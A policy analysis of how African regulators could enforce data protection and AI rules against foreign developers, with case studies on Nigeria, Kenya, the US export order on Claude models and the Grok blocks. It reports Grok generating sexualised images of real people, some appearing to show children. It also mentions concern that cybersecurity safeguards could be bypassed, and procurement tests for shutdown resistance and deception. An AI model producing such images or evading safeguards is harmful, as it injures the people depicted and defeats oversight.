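The United States can put pressure on a regulator's government even when the company has little to lose in the country. In February 2025 the White House issued an order to prepare tariffs against foreign regulations. In June Canada dropped its tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In July the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including digital trade. In August Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes or regulations with further tariffs and limits on exports of advanced chips.

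These threats shift the decision from the data protection commissioner to the trade minister. The commissioner can weigh a fine against the harm to users, but the minister has to weigh it against, say, jobs in Kenyan factories that make clothes for American shops. The minister may think a $1 million fine is not worth the risk, even if the commissioner has a perfect case and plenty of staff.

Canada's retreat is the clearest evidence that American pressure can work, and Canada is far richer than any African state. But that dispute was over a tax, which costs companies much more than most privacy orders. The African evidence is mixed. Nigeria's data protection commission settled with Meta eight months after the White House's February order, but its need for money could also explain the settlement. Nigeria's consumer commission continued its case and won on appeal in April 2025, and Uganda issued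 its order to Google that July. Nobody has shown that American pressure stopped a particular African case.

AI rules may attract more of this pressure than data protection rules did, because the American government treats leadership in AI as a strategic goal. Anton Leicht, a critic whose arguments Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even for the European Union. He concludes that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI models.

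### When the developer's home state decides

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a home state can act. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer in San Francisco, to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

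The government was concerned that the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks could be bypassed. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's view. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

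Anthropic had disabled the models by the day after the Commerce Department's order, while Nigeria's consumer commission took 38 months to reach its decision about Meta. The department needed only one letter, not a larger staff than the commission's, because Anthropic's headquarters, managers and much of its business are within reach of American law.

The order limited foreign states' ability to inspect the models. If Kenya had passed a law requiring developers to let its officials test their models, and Anthropic had agreed, Anthropic would still have broken American law by letting a Kenyan official use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during those 18 days. Kenya could not have changed that with more money, staff or political will.

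One 18-day interruption affecting two models from one company is limited evidence. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a hospital in Lagos that used them would not have been affected. The episode still weakens smaller states' bargaining position, because they can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their own rules. South Africa's Information Regulator already lists geopolitical tension as a risk to its access to services hosted abroad.

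### Which constraint binds at each step

Each shortage matters most at a different point in the enforcement chain.

| Step | What usually binds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Access to information | Brazil learned of Meta's AI training from Meta's own policy |
| Establish jurisdiction | Law | Uganda's Act reaches companies abroad, so its office could rule against Google |
| Investigate | Capacity, then access for duties on the model itself | Kenya's office starts about one investigation a month on its own initiative |
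| Decide | Political will | Ireland's draft fines; the Nigerian settlement |
| Survive appeal | Law, then the litigation budget | Nigeria's advertising regulator; South Africa's plan to settle cases |
| Collect or compel | Leverage | Meta's unpaid $220 million fine; Brazil's quick result |

The main constraint also varies by state. In Lesotho, which still has no commission fifteen years after passing its law, the first obstacle is political will. Appointing commissioners costs little compared with running a full authority, so poverty is a weak explanation for the delay. Extra money for enforcement would achieve nothing until there was a commission with the power to spend it.

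In a small country with a functioning authority, the main obstacle to action against a foreign company is a lack of leverage. More staff would still help the authority deal with local banks, hospitals and lenders, which cannot easily leave. Extra staff would help much less with a frontier developer, unless the authority asked for something the developer already provides elsewhere.

The claim that capacity is the main constraint fits Kenya and South Africa best. Their markets are big enough for companies to want to stay, their authorities have the legal power to issue orders, and both authorities have far more complaints than investigators. But more staff would not be enough without better laws, because even a well-prepared case against a frontier developer would be limited by the low maximum fines in both countries.

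Nigeria and Brazil are large enough markets for their regulators to win concessions from a company like Meta. How much a regulator wins depends more on how hard it is willing to push, and on whether its government supports it when the company or the US government pushes back.

All of these states would need a binding duty on the model itself, then a developer that opened its records, and perhaps the American government's permission, before capacity limited enforcement. The number of engineers in the regulator's office would then determine how much it could find out.

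## What would the AI rules now adopted or proposed ask regulators to do?

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had no binding rules on general-purpose AI at the end of July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues. But Kenya and Nigeria had bills before their legislatures, and those bills are the best available guide to the work an African regulator would take on.

### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

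Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, is sponsoring Kenya's bill. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The bill then went to a committee, which invited public comments (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). At the end of August it was still awaiting its second reading, according to the parliamentary tracker Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*.

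Kenya's bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, separate from the data protection office. It could enter premises, inspect AI systems on reasonable notice, demand documents, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 bodies created specifically for AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only four, including Kenya's proposed office, have enforcement powers.

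The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The bill would ban systems that pose an unacceptable risk. The high-risk level covers systems used in sectors such as health, education, farming, finance and public administration. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary, reproduces the duties of deployers and of providers, who develop systems and market them under their own names. The provider or deployer must assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, and keep records of training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. The provider must also send the commissioner a compliance report every year.

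A frontier developer would often fall outside the main offences. The bill classifies systems by use and has no category for general-purpose models. If a Nairobi hospital uses a foreign model to decide which patients to see first, the hospital is the deployer. It is an offence to deploy or operate a banned system, or to deploy a high-risk one without assessing it, so a company that only trained the model commits neither. The hospital might have to keep records of training data it has never seen. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note that customers may be unable to get this information from suppliers because of intellectual property, security or weak contracts.

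A developer that sold a chatbot directly to Kenyans would have duties of its own, such as telling users about the system's limitations. The commissioner would then need someone to send a notice to, but neither Parliament's digest nor Oraro's commentary includes a duty on foreign providers to appoint a local representative. A court could impose a fine of up to KSh 5 million ($39,000), the same maximum as in the Data Protection Act, and could also send a person to prison for up to two years. The commissioner's own fines would depend on later regulations.

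The text also contains mistakes. The clause on penalties refers to offences under section 34, but clause 34 concerns public bodies and the offences are in clause 35. The clause on the new office's budget mentions the "Data Commissioner", which suggests that the drafters reused wording from the Data Protection Act. The committee can easily correct both. If it does not correct the first, a company's lawyers could argue that the penalties apply to no offence.

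### Nigeria's bills

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill covers AI alongside electronic signatures and paperless government. Its supporters have repeatedly expected it to pass soon. In November 2025 allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025) reported that the president would probably sign it that week. By January the expected date was March, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, told an AI summit in Lagos in July that the bill was at its third reading and would pass within weeks. At the end of that month, Schwab and colleagues still listed it as a bill in committee.

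Nigeria's bill would make the National Information Technology Development Agency the regulator. The agency lent technical staff to the consumer commission for its case against Meta. It would classify AI systems by risk and require annual impact assessments for important uses in finance, public administration and surveillance. Fines could reach ₦10 million or 2 per cent, the same figures as in the Data Protection Act. Schwab and colleagues report that the bill would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors. They found no prohibitions in it and no duty to report incidents.

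Salisu said the bill would apply to service providers established inside or outside Nigeria, which would settle the question of jurisdiction on paper. A separate bill from Senator Ned Nwoko would amend the Data Protection Act to require social media platforms to keep a physical office in Nigeria, which would give regulators a local address to write to. A Senate committee held a hearing on it on 23 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Senate Pushes to Compel Social Media Giants to Open Nigeria Offices* (2026). It is unclear whether a company that offers only a chatbot would count as a social media platform. An office also costs much more than a local representative, who could be a lawyer on a small retainer, so a developer with few Nigerian customers might prefer to block them.

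Nigeria also has not settled who should regulate AI. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* describes a rival bill from 2025 that would set up a National AI Commission. A new commission would need its own offices, managers and lawyers before it could open a case.

### Policies and strategies elsewhere

South Africa has less than either country. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no other South African text that met their test for inclusion. Angola and Morocco have approached AI through data protection law. Egypt has a national AI policy programme. Okoro and Radeljić conclude that the problem in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa is often that AI rules are scattered across data protection, finance and cybersecurity law, rather than missing.

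The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, encourages member states to develop their own laws and institutions. It does not bind companies, and the Union has no AI regulator to enforce it.

| Instrument | Status | Who would enforce it | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI bill | Awaiting second reading at the end of August 2026 | A new AI commissioner | Duties on providers, but no local representative |
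| Nigeria's digital economy bill | At third reading in July 2026, according to the committee's chair | The existing technology agency | Covers service providers established abroad |
| Nigeria's local office bill | Public hearing in July 2026 | Probably the data protection commission | Physical office for social media platforms |
| Angola's data protection reform | Proposed | The data protection authority | Limits on data scraping |
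| South Africa's draft AI policy | Withdrawn in April 2026 | Nobody | None |
| African Union strategy | Endorsed in July 2024 | Nobody | None |

### How twenty jurisdictions compare

A comparison with other countries that lack a frontier developer helps show whether the African texts are unusually weak. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of their twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. An AI model suggested most of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

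The search found 101 instruments with 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland as well as the three African countries, so wealth alone does not explain the lack of binding rules.

One paper found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but the paper's detailed count includes the Korean one.

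Rules that require an evaluation seldom specify what a model must do to pass. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation may assess itself. Only two, one from the EU and one from the UK, mention testing how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. A regulator that adopted most of these texts would still have to write its own tests.

The mapping is limited as evidence about enforcement. The researchers picked countries to cover a range of regions and sizes, so the percentages do not represent all countries. They also recorded what each text requires and which powers each body has, but not the bodies' staff or budgets. Adams and colleagues come closer to measuring practice. They found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a government had an active AI framework, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South. Only 28 of their 135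 countries had set up independent oversight bodies.

### Four parts of a duty to report incidents

Schwab and colleagues argue that a law requiring companies to report serious incidents must specify four things: who receives the report, what event triggers the duty to report, the deadline, and the consequence for missing it. If any of these is absent, they argue, nobody can enforce the duty in practice.

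Almost every country fails this test. Of the 27 incident-reporting provisions in the mapping, 19 set no consequence for breaking them. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence: two in EU law, and a Brazilian rule that courts must report problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours. The EU's duty on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models fails because it only requires a report "without undue delay". The test may be too strict here. A vague deadline mainly makes short delays harder to punish, and a court would probably still find that a developer who waited a year had broken the rule.

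Kenya's bill has no incident-reporting duty as such. The closest thing is the annual compliance report for high-risk systems.

| Part | Kenya's AI bill |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The AI commissioner |
| Trigger | None; the report is due whether or not anything has gone wrong |
| Deadline | Once a year |
| Consequence | A fine of up to KSh 1 million (about $7,750), six months in prison, or both |

If a faulty diagnostic system harmed patients in January, its provider could wait until the next annual report to tell the commissioner, and the bill does not specify that the report must mention such harm. The commissioner could demand documents sooner, but would first have to hear about the harm from a patient, a doctor or a journalist. Kenya has promised an incident-reporting channel in its national strategy, but the channel does not yet exist.

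One more clause could supply the trigger and a shorter deadline. Regulations alone might be enough, since the bill lets the minister set the content of compliance reports. But a complete duty would add to the regulator's work, as breach notices already do in South Africa. The four-part test also leaves out whether the regulator can reach the company, and a foreign developer with no office or representative in Kenya could ignore even a well-drafted clause.

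### The work behind each duty

Each kind of duty needs a different mix of people, skills and access. The table covers duties in the Kenyan and Nigerian bills, and its last two rows cover duties that neither bill contains.

| Duty | Work for the regulator | Skills | Access to the model | Who must be reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Open the service and look; handle complaints | General | None | Whoever offers the service |
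| Register high-risk systems | Collect entries and find missing ones | Clerical | None | Deployer |
| Assess impact before use | Read the assessment and question it | Law, statistics, knowledge of the sector | Usually documents only | Deployer, and provider for technical details |
| Report on compliance every year | Chase late reports, read them, follow up | The same | Documents only | Provider |
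| Pass a conformity audit | Test accuracy, bias and security | Data science | The working system and its data | Deployer and provider |
| Report serious incidents | Read reports within days and find the cause | Engineering | Usage logs, sometimes the model | Whoever holds the logs |
| Evaluate a model before release | Design tests or check the developer's | Machine learning, biology, cybersecurity | The unreleased model, perhaps with safeguards off | Developer |

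A rough calculation for Kenya shows how much of this work an ordinary office could do. The bill would require the commissioner to review the assessments for every high-risk system in the public sector. If each of the 47 counties used five such systems and each review took one person a week, the 235 reviews would occupy five or six people for a year of 220 working days. Reading 1,000 annual reports from providers at half a day each would take two or three more people. If two people spent four weeks on each audit, 100 audits would need 18 people.

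That makes about 26 people, roughly a quarter of the staff of Kenya's data protection office. At that office's average pay they would cost about $410,000 a year, although data scientists would want higher pay. The estimate depends mainly on the number of audits, since halving the audits would reduce the staff needed by nine.

The commissioner would also have sixteen functions, including nationwide AI literacy programmes, controlled trials of new products, and research on environmental effects and job losses. These could easily be funded first, as publicity is at the data protection office.

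Even with more auditors, Kenya would have no way to evaluate a frontier model before release. The bill does not require developers to submit one, and the commissioner's right to enter premises is of little use when the model is on computers in another country.

### What Kenya copied from Europe, and what it left out

Kenya's bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). Its four levels of risk are the clearest example. Some technology policy specialists in Kenya consider the bill premature and too influenced by the European model (Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*).

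The EU's law divides the work among many organisations. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, private certification bodies check some of the rest, standards bodies write the technical details, and authorities in 27 countries supervise the market. Kenya's bill would have one new office classify systems, write guidelines on security and bias, and carry out conformity audits. Kenya would thus have fewer people than the EU, each with more tasks. Schwab and colleagues read the bill as also letting a regulator accredit private auditors, but the clauses Oraro reproduces contain no such scheme, so regulations would have to create it.

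Some of these tasks cost about the same in a small country as in a large one. If ten people at Kenyan salaries could write and update the guidelines, they would cost about 0.3 US cents per person a year in Kenya and about 7 cents in Lesotho. The Lesotho figure is more than half of what Kenya spends per person on its whole data protection office.

Kenya's bill also leaves out the parts of the EU AI Act that matter most for frontier developers, which are its separate duties for general-purpose models and its requirement that many foreign providers appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that other countries made the same choice, mostly adopting the EU's high-risk category but not its category for general-purpose models.

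Even the EU finds its own AI law hard to carry out. Schwab and colleagues cite an assessment that the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has too few resources, and the Office is buying outside technical help. An amendment in July postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the August 2026 start date that Okoro and Radeljić give is out of date.

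Copying European rules has advantages for a small state. A regulator can use European guidance and decisions instead of starting from nothing, and companies can reuse the documents they prepared for the EU. Many African firms will face the European rules anyway. Okoro and Radeljić give the example of a company that produces a credit score in Lagos or Nairobi, which may fall under the AI Act if a European lender uses the score. European customers may also write similar requirements into contracts.

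These advantages are largest when the same paperwork satisfies both the local duty and the European one. Kenya's bill would also require assessments of the effect on jobs and let its commissioner draw up a separate classification, so companies would have to prepare some documents for Kenya alone.

The burden would also fall on people with no European business. In *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) worries about a student who launches a small digital project and meets rules designed for billion-dollar companies. The bill's text partly supports this concern. All providers, large or small, must disclose how they identify and reduce bias. Failing to do so is an offence, and a student in Nairobi is much easier to prosecute than a developer in San Francisco. A homework app could also need a risk assessment and a human rights assessment, because education is one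 of the high-risk sectors.

### Should the law come before the capacity?

The best argument for passing an ambitious law early is that a parliament cannot fund an office that does not exist. The accounting firm EY (2026) summarises the memorandum attached to Kenya's bill as arguing that a dedicated oversight institution is needed because of gaps in current law. Once appointed, a commissioner has the job of requesting a budget each year and explaining to Parliament what the office could not do without one.

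Experience with data protection offers some support for this. The Kenyan and South African authorities both obtained budgets and staff after their laws passed, but Lesotho still has no commission. A law makes funding possible but not necessarily likely, and three cases are too few to show how often funding follows.

Delaying legislation also has drawbacks. In February 2026, according to iAfrica, Kenya's High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights to privacy and equality. Without a statute, judges decide such questions one case at a time, and only when somebody can afford to sue.

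Richer countries such as the UK, Japan and Canada have taken the opposite route, building bodies that can evaluate models first and leaving legal duties for later. The UK's institute now tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit. This works partly because developers have reasons to cooperate with the British government. Companies would probably submit fewer models to a Kenyan institute without legal powers.

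An unfunded law can also do harm. Officials with a long list of offences and little money will tend to pursue the easiest cases, which are local and small, and companies may learn that they can ignore the rest of the law. Parliament could reduce this risk by phasing in the duties, as the EU has done. The register and the duty to inform users could start as soon as the office opened, because both need few specialists, and audits could start once the office had hired people to do them. Kenya's bill, as Oraro reproduces it, has no such timetable, but it requires a review of the law every three years.

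## What can a state do without the developer's cooperation?

A foreign developer can ignore a regulator's letter, but the banks, ministries and phone companies that bring its model to the public usually cannot. A state can therefore put duties on firms that need its licence, attach conditions to what it buys, require registration to enter its market, give orders to app stores and payment companies, or tell internet providers to block a service. None of these measures takes many staff, but most of the burden falls on the public, and some are easy to evade.

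### Duties on licensed firms

A bank cannot trade without a licence, and its supervisor can inspect it, restrict its business or close it. If the supervisor tells banks to use an AI model only after an independent security review, each bank has to get the developer's help or do without the model, so the demand reaches the developer through its paying customers.

Schwab and colleagues argue that this works even when the rules are only guidance. They examined five documents on AI in finance from India, Israel, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. None is a statute, but the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable because the bodies that issued them have powers over the firms they cover. The UAE's central bank, for example, requires licensed institutions to have outside specialists review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. According to an expert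 review of the UAE findings, this guidance works like binding law because an institution that ignores it could lose its licence.

The study recorded what the documents require, not whether banks obeyed, so the evidence of obedience is limited to a plausible mechanism and a few expert opinions. Kenya offers a more direct comparison, because Elon Musk controls both Starlink, a satellite internet service, and the social network X. Starlink followed a directive from Kenya's telecoms regulator, the Communications Authority, and told its Kenyan customers to show identification in person by 30 April 2026 or risk losing service (TechMoran's *Starlink Sets April 30, 2026 Deadline for In-Person ID Verification in Kenya* (2026)). X had still not opened the Kenyan office that the government had demanded in January 2025. Starlink needs a telecoms licence to operate, while X had reached Kenyans for years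 without one. However, Starlink's customers bore most of the trouble, so a demand that burdened the company more might have met more resistance.

This kind of supervision takes little extra staff time because regulators already carry out the inspections. If a central bank added two days of questions about AI to its yearly inspection of each of 40 banks, the extra work would take 80 working days, less than half of one person's year. Other regulators already use inspections to check technical duties. Kenya's Communications Authority announced that it would inspect operators of critical computer systems for compliance with new rules on digital certificates, which prove a system's identity (Radio Generation's *Kenya sets January 2026 deadline for licensed digital certification adoption*).

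Customers pay for the extra checks, and some banks may give up tools that would have caught fraud. A bank can evade the duty by moving the work to an affiliate that needs no licence, or its staff can paste customer records into a chatbot on their own phones.

The duty is also limited to what the supervisor already regulates. Financial firms typically report data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions, so the regulator may never learn of a model failure that causes none of these. Of the 97 sector-specific provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only four concern evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of those is enforceable. Rules for banks and hospitals also do not protect someone who uses a chatbot at home with no bank or hospital involved.

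A regulator can sometimes get results without threatening to revoke a licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. The businesses were within the agency's jurisdiction, and any customer could see whether a chatbot was labelled. The evidence is one person's account, and the duty was modest. The same expert accepted that rules made by agencies instead of legislatures have a democratic deficit.

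### Should sector regulators take on data protection work?

Cenfri, a South African research organisation, proposes that overburdened data protection authorities share their work with industry regulators. Those regulators could write and enforce rules for their sector under the authority's oversight, get more freedom to interpret the national law, or help draft guidance. Financial regulators are the obvious candidates because many enforced rules on customer data before their countries had data protection laws.

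If other regulators took over a fifth of the complaints that Kenya's data protection office handles, the office might free enough staff time for a year-long investigation of one AI developer. But it would have to not use that time for more routine complaints.

Cenfri's examples are weaker than its argument. South Africa's Information Regulator has issued codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus, but industry associations drafted them, so they are evidence that companies can write rules but not that a second regulator can enforce them. In the UK, the financial regulator and the data protection regulator sign agreements on who does what and run joint projects on AI. Both are well funded by African standards, so their cooperation is weak evidence that a strong regulator can cover for a weak one.

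A financial supervisor may also be reluctant to punish a bank over a privacy breach, because its main job is to keep banks solvent. Cenfri reads the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area as obliging members to keep a general data protection law with a dedicated authority, which would prevent a state from handing all data protection enforcement to its financial supervisor.

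Parliament would need to write the shared powers into law. Otherwise a central bank that policed personal data could lose in court for exceeding its powers, as Nigeria's advertising regulator did.

### Conditions on what the state buys

A government that buys an AI system can withhold payment until the supplier proves that the system works as promised, so it does not have to collect a fine. If a health ministry signs a $2 million contract and holds back 10 per cent until the system passes its tests, that $200,000 is about five times the largest fine that Kenya's data protection office can impose.

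Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but the check sheets in its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI require suppliers to test the system before release and again after a major update to the model. Developers replace their models often, so test results from an older version may be a poor guide to the current one. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a Japanese ministry's guidance to mean "obey" because they want to keep winning contracts.

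The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use a more searching assessment framework, which covers whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. African regulators have no legal power to make a developer test a model for these properties. An agency without its own testers would have to rely on the supplier's answers, but it could write them into the contract and withhold payment if they turned out to be false.

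A ministry in a small country could copy these check sheets at almost no cost. It would find it harder to change a developer's terms, because its contract would be worth far less than a Japanese one. Strict conditions may also raise prices, discourage bidders and delay systems that clinics need. Officials can avoid the conditions by accepting a free trial or a donated system, which leaves them no payment to withhold. Staff can also use free chatbots without any contract.

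The state also has to enforce these conditions against its own departments, which may want the system quickly. South Africa's experience is discouraging, since two government departments there are still fighting fines from the national regulator.

### Registration and local offices

A state can require a company to register, appoint a local representative or open an office before it may serve the public. This takes the regulator little work, as Uganda's order telling Google to register showed, and gives it an address for legal papers. An office also brings staff and property within reach of the local courts.

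Kenya has twice demanded that foreign platforms open local offices. The first order, in January 2025, covered Meta, X, TikTok, YouTube and others, according to Techpoint Africa. In May 2026 the minister for digital affairs, William Kabogo, told the Senate that X had temporary permission to operate on condition that it opened an office within three months (ITWeb Africa's *Kenya orders X to open local office in 90 days*). X had evidently not complied with the first order. Kabogo was taking the same approach to Meta and TikTok, according to Mwanaspoti's *Musk's X given three months to open Nairobi office*. X's deadline passed in August, and it had apparently neither opened an office nor been suspended.

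The second order is backed by a stronger penalty, because the Communications Authority can now suspend platforms that do not comply. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge suspended X nationwide after it failed to name a legal representative. X named one, paid its fines and returned in October. But Brazil is a far bigger market than Kenya, which had about 13 million social media users in January 2024.

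HapaKenya's *Why Kenya's ultimatum to X to set up an office locally* (2026) accepts the government's aims but considers a physical office within 90 days unnecessary. If the aim is to deliver legal papers, a local lawyer with authority to accept them would be enough, and would have prevented Meta's argument about its address in Lagos. But a lawyer would hold none of the company's money, so lawmakers could also require a deposit as large as the maximum fine.

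The public suffers if companies decide a market is not worth the trouble. *Why Tech Companies Are Struggling to Operate in Kenya* (Ngugi, 2026) describes regulatory hurdles for companies ranging from the cooking-fuel supplier KOKO Networks to the video-streaming service Twitch. These cases do not show that requiring AI developers to appoint a representative would drive any of them out. But the requirement would burden small developers most, and without them the largest would face less competition.

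Kenya's Online Safety Bill would require social networks and search engines to assess the risks of their services every year, with fines of up to KSh 500 million ($3.9 million), a hundred times the maximum under the Data Protection Act, according to *Social Media Companies Face KES 500 Million Fines Under Kenya's Proposed Law* (Ngugi, 2026). A minister could extend the bill to other kinds of service, which might include chatbots. A developer that saved $1 million by breaking the rules would be deterred only if it expected at least a 26 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine. If the developer has no office or deposit in Kenya, the chance is probably much lower.

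### App stores and payment companies

Most people install apps through Apple's or Google's store, and both companies can remove an app in one country while leaving it available in others. A regulator with the legal power to order a removal needs only to identify the app and give reasons. The regulator still depends on a foreign company, but that company has no particular interest in defending another firm's chatbot.

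An order to remove an app from app stores limits new installations more than existing use. People can still open a chatbot in a web browser, and Android users can install apps from other sources. Developers also sell access directly to businesses, whose software connects to the model without an app.

Payment orders are more useful against paid services. A central bank can tell the banks and mobile-money companies it licenses not to pass on subscription payments to a developer that has broken the law. Customers with foreign cards or cryptocurrency can still pay, and the orders don't affect free services. Local businesses that depend on the model would also lose access to it.

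Payment companies can also help collect fines if they are holding money owed to the developer. During the Brazilian dispute over X, the judge ordered banks to transfer about $3 million from the accounts of X and Starlink to cover X's fines, though Starlink protested that it was a separate company. Few developers have a sister company with local accounts, so most states would have to intercept subscription payments instead.

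### How three countries blocked Grok

Early in 2026, users of X got Grok, the frontier developer xAI's AI model, to undress people in photographs. The Media Online's *AI deepfake abuse on X sparks global scrutiny over platform safety* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI at first responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers.

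India sent X a formal notice on 2 January and asked for a report within 72 hours, according to NTV Kenya's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI photos*. Malaysia sent notices on 3 and 8 January (The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026)). Three governments in South-East Asia then blocked Grok, starting with Indonesia (Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026)).

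| Country | Block began | Block ended | Length | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | About 1 February, on conditions | About three weeks | Written commitment to prevent abuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | Meeting with the government; X confirmed new safeguards |
| Philippines | 15 or 16 January | 21 January | Five or six days | xAI promised to remove pornographic content and deepfakes |

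The Indonesian details come from ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* and MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026), and the Malaysian details come from Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). For the Philippines, MARKETECH APAC's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions* (2026) dates the block to 16 January, while Newswav's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* gives 15 January.

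In mid-January, days after the first two blocks, X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also promised to stop people creating images of anyone in underwear or bikinis where such images are illegal (Citizen Digital's *Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*). A country with a clear law against these images could benefit without taking any action of its own.

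The blocks probably helped bring about these changes, but X was also under pressure from larger markets. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, shortly before X's announcement (Ofcom, 2026). The European Union opened one on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Malaysian and Philippine cases are better evidence of what a block can achieve alone. Malaysia had issued two notices without getting safeguards it considered effective, but X's representatives met the government within ten days of the block. The Philippines imposed its block after X's worldwide announcement, and xAI contacted officials with promises within a week, though some of these may only have repeated what X had already announced.

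The blocks were easy to evade. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) explains that both governments relied on the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. Local internet providers stopped giving out Grok's address, so users switched to another directory or connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Even so, a company loses the customers who do not bother to get round a block, and if they are four in five of its users, it loses most of its business in that country.

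The public lost little, because people could use other chatbots. A block on a model that hospitals and software companies had built into their own systems would do much more harm. A block would also fail against models that developers publish for anyone to download, since copies already on local computers would keep working.

### What African authorities did about Grok

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa did not block Grok. *African voices unite against Grok's AI image abuse* (Moyo, 2026), published on 9 January, the day before Indonesia acted, reported anger in all three countries. It quoted content creators and Nana Nwachukwu, a Nigerian researcher who had analysed hundreds of requests to Grok, but named no African regulator that had taken action. Nwachukwu found that many targets were women from conservative societies, including in West Africa, where such images can have severe social consequences.

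In South Africa, a minister targeted by the images condemned them, according to ITWeb. A civil society group, Moxii Africa, sent a letter of demand to X and several government departments. In her foreword to the Information Regulator's annual plan, the regulator's chair also condemned Grok and called for changes to the law, but announced no case against X.

The KenSafeSpace Coalition (2026), a group of Kenyan campaigners that was visiting Dublin that month, cited the new EU investigation in its call for stronger accountability. The data protection authorities of Kenya and Nigeria signed February's joint statement on AI-generated images, which carries no penalties. Kenya's order to X in May came closest to enforcement. Kabogo announced it while senators were debating deepfakes.

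Staff shortages do not explain this difference well. Malaysia sent two notices in six days and then restricted access, which a handful of officials could do anywhere. The country had a communications regulator with the power to order a block and a minister willing to back it. Kenya's interior ministry acted as firmly when it suspended Worldcoin in 2023, but no African minister did the same over Grok. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, sees the three blocks as the start of a regional pattern, and each government after the first had a neighbour's example to follow.

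### The danger of censorship

Restraint may also have been safer, because a government can use the same kind of order to block a chatbot that digitally undresses women and a network that protesters use to organise. Several African governments have blocked online services for political reasons.

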